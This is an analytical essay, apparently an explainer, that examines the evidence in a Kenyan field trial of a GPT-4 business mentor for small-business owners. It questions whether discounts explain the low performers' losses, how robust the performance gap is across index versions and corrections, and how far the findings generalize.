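The trial does not show that discounts or advertising caused the low performers' losses. The team did not randomize which suggestions owners received, and the keyword counts do not measure how deep the discounts were or whether sales rose. High performers in the guide group mentioned discounts or advertising most often, at 55%. The mentor raised the rate among low performers to 53%, so in this respect they behaved much like the most successful owners. Perhaps high performers can afford discounts that weaker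 businesses cannot, or use them more skillfully, but in that case the choice to discount would not explain why the two halves had different results.

The shift also looks too small to explain the loss by itself. If the whole loss came from the additional 12% of low performers who took up discounts or advertising, each of them would have had to lose about two-thirds of their income to bring the average down by 8%. Discounting can explain the loss only if the mentor also led many owners who would have discounted anyway to cut prices further, or if the keywords missed many owners who discounted.

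The evidence about high performers has similar limits. The 11% who mentioned AI were about 17 people. If they alone accounted for the average gain of 15%, their incomes would have more than doubled. Others may have benefited without mentioning AI. Success may also have prompted the mentions, since owners who have had a good month have more reason to thank the mentor.

The high performers in the examples used generic tactics too. The owner with the gaming accessories also offered cashback to loyal customers. A poultry farmer who bought chicks that the mentor had recommended also cut some prices to compete. A car-wash owner gave a free wash to anyone who had paid for three that week.

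### The authors' conclusion about judgment

In April 2026 the researchers presented the choice-of-advice explanation to managers in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. They write that the key factor was whether an owner "had the judgment to distinguish good AI advice from bad", and that the generic changes "often eroded margins". The Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the research, *The Real AI Divide Isn’t Who Uses It Most*, gives the same explanation and quotes the paper's conclusion that AI's impact "depends critically on user judgment".

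The evidence does not support such a firm conclusion. The trial measured earlier revenue and profit rather than judgment, and these also depend on location, savings, line of work and luck. Lack of money is an obvious alternative explanation. Solar power, gaming accessories and better chicks all cost something up front, while anyone can offer a discount immediately. A low performer might recognize the better idea but be unable to pay for it. Low performers may also have cut prices because they urgently needed customers, in which case harder problems led to different choices and both explanations are partly right. In the later 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues said they did not know whether low performers' choices could be improved or whether the losses reflected deeper differences in skill.

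The article for managers is less accurate in other ways too. It states that 80% of the owners had never used ChatGPT or a similar tool, but in the trial's opening surveys 36% were using ChatGPT every week. It also claims that every owner received generic suggestions such as lowering prices, but about one in eight treated owners never messaged the mentor. In the published list of the mentor's hundred most common suggestions, headings about promotions or discounts appear only 32 times in total, though loyalty programs, which often involve discounts, appear about 100 times.

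Most of their practical advice is sensible whichever explanation is right. They tell managers to check whether an average effect hides harm to particular groups, and to track who uses an AI tool, what they ask it and what they do afterwards. They also suggest giving the tool more information about the user's finances and competitors, and referring high-stakes decisions to a person. Only two recommendations, tighter limits for weaker performers and warnings about tactics that destroy margins, depend on the judgment explanation. If low performers lost money because they lacked capital, a warning against discounts would not help them buy the solar panel.

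## Whether the gap is established and how far it carries

Both explanations hold only if the mentor really affected low and high performers differently. The main reason to doubt this is that the p-value of 0.01 comes from one of four registered versions of the performance index. In two of the other versions, the gap is about half as large and could easily be due to chance.

### Shillings or logarithms

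In the February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues report all four versions. The estimates below are in standard deviations, with standard errors in parentheses. They use every answer, so they differ slightly from the main results, which leave out owners who missed a later survey. The last two p-values are calculated from the estimates and their standard errors.

| Version of the index | Low performers | High performers | The gap | p for the gap |
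|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shillings, winsorized at the 99th percentile | −0.09 (0.03) | 0.18 (0.10) | 0.26 (0.11) | 0.012 |
| Shillings, winsorized at the 95th | −0.14 (0.05) | 0.10 (0.09) | 0.23 (0.10) | 0.025 |
| Inverse hyperbolic sine, 99th | −0.10 (0.09) | 0.05 (0.08) | 0.14 (0.12) | about 0.25 |
| Inverse hyperbolic sine, 95th | −0.10 (0.09) | 0.02 (0.07) | 0.12 (0.12) | about 0.31 |

The authors object to the transformed versions mainly because these give far too much weight to reports of zero income, and the arithmetic supports this objection. The inverse hyperbolic sine of the median monthly profit, 14,000 shillings, is 10.24, while that of zero is 0. A 10% rise in profit adds only 0.095, so 107 such owners would each need a 10% gain to offset one report of zero. The weight given to a zero also depends on the unit. If the team had recorded profits in thousands of shillings, a zero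 would have counted only a third as much, and a 10% gain would have counted the same.

The zeros matter even though they were only about 1% of the answers. Judging by the 5th and 95th percentiles, the logarithm of monthly profit had an s.d. of about 0.9 before the trial. Adding 1% of zeros would raise this to about 1.4, and the zeros would then account for more than half of the variance.

This is a good reason to distrust the transformed index, but it doesn't make a weak result strong. Suppose the mentor had lowered every low performer's income by 8% and raised every high performer's by 15%. On the transformed scale, that gap would be between 0.16 and 0.24 s.d., depending on the number of zeros. With a standard error of 0.12, a gap had to be at least 0.33 s.d. for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The transformed results are therefore consistent with both the reported gap and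 no gap.

Their second argument, that amounts of money are better suited to studying inequality, is reasonable, but the abstracts of both 2024 drafts and the published paper describe the effects as percentages. Using shillings also makes a gap easier to find, because a 5% rise in everyone's income would give high performers a larger gain in shillings. This can't fully explain the gap, though, because the estimate for low performers is negative in all four versions.

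In the later 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues attribute their weakest results to "inappropriately applying" the transformation. They had registered it themselves in August 2023, when the main critique they cite, by the economists Jiafeng Chen and Jonathan Roth, had been public since December 2022. They could have estimated proportional changes with a Poisson regression, which accepts zeros without exaggerating them. They used one to analyze counts of uncommon words, but neither the February draft's appendix nor the published appendix reports one for income.

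### How much depends on the highest incomes

The choice between the 95th and 99th percentiles matters more than it appears to in the table. The lower cap reduces the gap only from 0.26 to 0.23 s.d., but it also shrinks the s.d. itself. The low performers' results give a rough idea of how much. Few of them earned enough for either cap to affect them, so their loss in shillings should be about the same under both. But in s.d. their loss rises from 0.09 to 0.14, which implies that the s.d. shrank by about a third. The lower cap therefore cuts the gap in shillings by roughly 40% and the high performers' gain by roughly 60%, so a gain of 15% would become about 6%.

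More than half of the estimated gain comes from incomes in the top 5%. Those incomes may be real, and if the mentor occasionally helped an owner make a lot of money, capping incomes at a low level would hide a real benefit. But chance also has the most influence when a result depends on a small number of very good weeks and months.

Otis and colleagues reply with plots of the full income distribution. The AI mentor group's incomes are shifted down among low performers and up among high performers, compared with the guide group's. They conclude that a handful of outliers did not produce the difference. That is convincing for the low performers, whose loss is clear under either cap. For the high performers, the plots suggest that some of the gain occurred below the top, but the average gain still depends heavily on the highest incomes.

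The authors also tested the later draft's machine-learning ranking on owners whose data had not been used to train the model. The mentor lowered performance by 0.27 s.d. in the lower half of the ranking and raised it by 0.35 s.d. in the upper half (p < 0.0001 for both). About two-thirds of the upper half were high performers, compared with one-third of the lower half. The test is the authors' best evidence that the mentor helped some owners and harmed others, but it also suggests that earlier performance only roughly predicts which owners benefit. The published appendix omits the test.

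Other changes to the analysis make less difference. The February draft includes a difference-in-differences regression, which compares how much each group's incomes changed from before the trial to after. Its estimates of the gap range from 0.21 to 0.28 s.d., all statistically significant. Without the control variables, the main estimate stays at 0.26 s.d. but is less precise (p ≈ 0.07). When the authors analyze the four amounts separately, the gap is about 0.3 s.d. for weekly revenue and both measures of profit, but only 0.15 s.d. and not significant for monthly revenue.

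### Correcting for several tests

Someone who runs enough tests will eventually get a low p-value by chance. The February draft did not correct its main results for this because they all concern a single registered outcome. The published appendix corrects them with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the p-values in a family of tests from lowest to highest and multiplies each by the number of tests divided by its rank.

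The gap had the lowest p-value of the three registered splits, so the procedure raises that p-value from 0.01 to 0.03. Otis and colleagues also correct the four main results as a family. That correction gives a p-value of 0.02 for both the gap and the low performers' loss, and it raises the p-value for the high performers' gain from 0.07 to 0.09.

The gap survives this correction, but the correction does not account for the choice to build the index with shillings rather than logarithms, or with the 99th percentile rather than the 95th. The trial was also barely large enough to detect a gap of the size it found, 0.27 s.d. It had an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the true gap was about 0.29 s.d. or more. Trials near that limit tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, because an estimate that chance had pushed downward would not have been significant. The true gap is therefore more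 likely to be smaller than 0.27 s.d. than larger.

The stated gap fell to "over 0.20" s.d., but the p-value stayed at about 0.01, as it would if only the standardization had changed. The fall is therefore not a further reason to doubt the gap.

### What the percentages mean

The headline percentages are less reliable than the effects in standard deviations from which they are calculated. In the February draft, Otis and colleagues multiply the effect on the index by the standard deviation of each of the four amounts, divide by that amount's average before the trial, and average the results. This gives a loss of 7.9% for low performers and a gain of 15.1% for high performers.

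The draft converts low performers' loss of 0.092 s.d. in monthly profit to 8.09%, and high performers' gain of 0.176 s.d. to 15.43%. Both work out at about 88% per s.d., so the draft appears to use the same s.d. and average income for both groups. If so, the percentages are shares of the average income in the whole sample, although the draft presents them as changes for a low performer and a high performer.

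The effects are percentages of the whole sample's average monthly profit, and low performers earned much less than that average. The draft does not give each half's average, but if low performers averaged 8,000 shillings, high performers must have averaged about 31,000. A loss of 8% of the sample's average is about 1,600 shillings, or 20% of that low-performer average. A gain of 15% is about 3,000 shillings, or 10% of the high-performer average. Low performers may therefore have lost a larger share of their own incomes than high performers gained.

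It is also unclear which figures were used in the conversion. Applying the same steps to the pre-trial averages and standard deviations in the published appendix gives a loss of about 12% and a gain of about 23%. The abstract of *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* gives "nearly 10%" and "over 15%", close to the draft's figures, but the published appendix has no table showing the conversion.

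### Self-reported incomes over two months

Owners reported all the income figures, answering survey questions that are standard for small businesses in developing countries. Mistakes that are equally common in both groups add noise but don't create a gap, so self-reporting would bias the results only if the mentor changed how owners answered. Low performers who had a few bad months before the trial and then recovered don't create a gap either, because the guide group had them too.

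Biased self-reports might explain the gap if owners with the mentor felt more pressure to report good news than owners with the guide. But that pressure would have raised reported incomes among low performers too, and theirs fell. Biased reporting more plausibly explains part of the high performers' gain. High performers mentioned the mentor in their survey answers far more often than low performers did, and an owner who is grateful for the advice may overestimate last month's profit.

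Better bookkeeping could lower reported profit without lowering actual profit, because the owner starts counting every expense. This probably doesn't explain the low performers' loss, since their reported monthly revenue also fell, by 0.07 s.d. (p = 0.01), and counting more expenses would not reduce revenue.

The short follow-up is a more serious limit. A poultry farmer who buys chicks pays for them now and sells the birds later. An owner who offers discounts loses money on each sale immediately but may win regular customers over the following months. Some of the low performers' loss could therefore be the cost of changes that paid off after the last survey, and some of the high performers' gain could have been temporary. Otis and colleagues acknowledge that longer-term effects may differ, because owners could learn to use the mentor better or some might realize they should close.

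In the Kenyan text-message trial, early gains had disappeared after a year, which social scientists had not foreseen when Mehmood asked them to predict the results. He attributes the early benefit among younger owners partly to longer hours and larger loans, neither of which is certain to last. The experts' mistake is a reason not to guess what happened to the owners in the AI trial after November 2023.

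### Why weaker workers gained in earlier studies

The February draft compares its results with four earlier studies of AI help with writing, programming, consulting and customer support. In all four, weaker workers gained more than stronger ones. The customer-support study followed 5,179 agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. With the assistant, agents resolved 14% more issues per hour on average. Novices and low-skilled agents resolved 34% more, while the most experienced agents hardly benefited.

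The authors attribute the contrast to how narrow those workers' tasks were. In their article for MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, they give other examples of open-ended work in which experience seems to matter. The most experienced software developers may benefit most from AI coding tools, and established authors have used AI to publish more, while newcomers have put out large numbers of dull books. They also mention that Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small vending business, which lost money because the model sold items below cost and gave products away.

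These examples support the idea that skilled people get more out of AI on open-ended work. They give weaker support to the more surprising part of the Kenyan result, that less successful people end up worse off with AI than without it. The vending business shows how well an AI system makes its own decisions, and it suggests that the mentor's advice may have been bad, in addition to business owners choosing badly which advice to follow.

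Other differences between the studies could explain the contrast. In the study of support agents, a "low performer" is a novice who lacks skill at the task being measured, whereas in Kenya it is an owner with a low income, who may be perfectly capable. The outcomes also differ, because an expert agent who already resolves issues quickly has little room to improve, while a shop's revenue has no such ceiling.

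The AI systems also had different information to draw on. In the customer-support study, the assistant seems to have passed on the habits of the best agents to newcomers, who had the most to learn from them. The Kenyan mentor had no comparable record of what successful Kenyan shopkeepers do. Otis and colleagues similarly suggest that gaps in GPT-4's training data may have contributed to the uneven effects, and that a model with better data might help even with the hardest business problems. If they are right, the pattern is due more to the limits of this particular mentor than to the nature of open-ended work.

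### Newer AI systems and wider use

The trial tested only one AI system, from 2023. The authors expect that improving the prompt, training the model further on relevant material or giving the owners more help could reduce the harm. In a Columbia Business School article, David Holtz goes further, saying the experiment is "just a few tweaks away" from something that would probably benefit the overwhelming majority of people. He also says there is some evidence that human coaches can help owners use AI advice.

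That is optimistic, since the trial compared only one version of the mentor with the guide and so can't show how a different version would perform. A newer model would probably give better advice, and it might ask about an owner's costs before recommending a discount. That would help if low performers lost money because the advice was poor or too general, but less so if they lacked the money to follow the better suggestions. A more persuasive mentor could also lead them to spend more on ideas they couldn't afford.

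The effects could also change as more businesses use AI. Owners in the trial probably competed little with one another. In the February draft, the authors divide the sample by county and line of work. Only two groups, food and clothing businesses in Nairobi, have more than 20 owners, and both have fewer than 40 in a city of more than four million people.

If most shops in a town had such a mentor, shops with the mentor would be competing with one another. A discount that attracts customers to one stall might attract none if every stall on the street had received the same advice. Otis and colleagues note that widespread use could lower everyone's profits by making businesses more alike and pushing prices down, or raise profits by spreading good practices.
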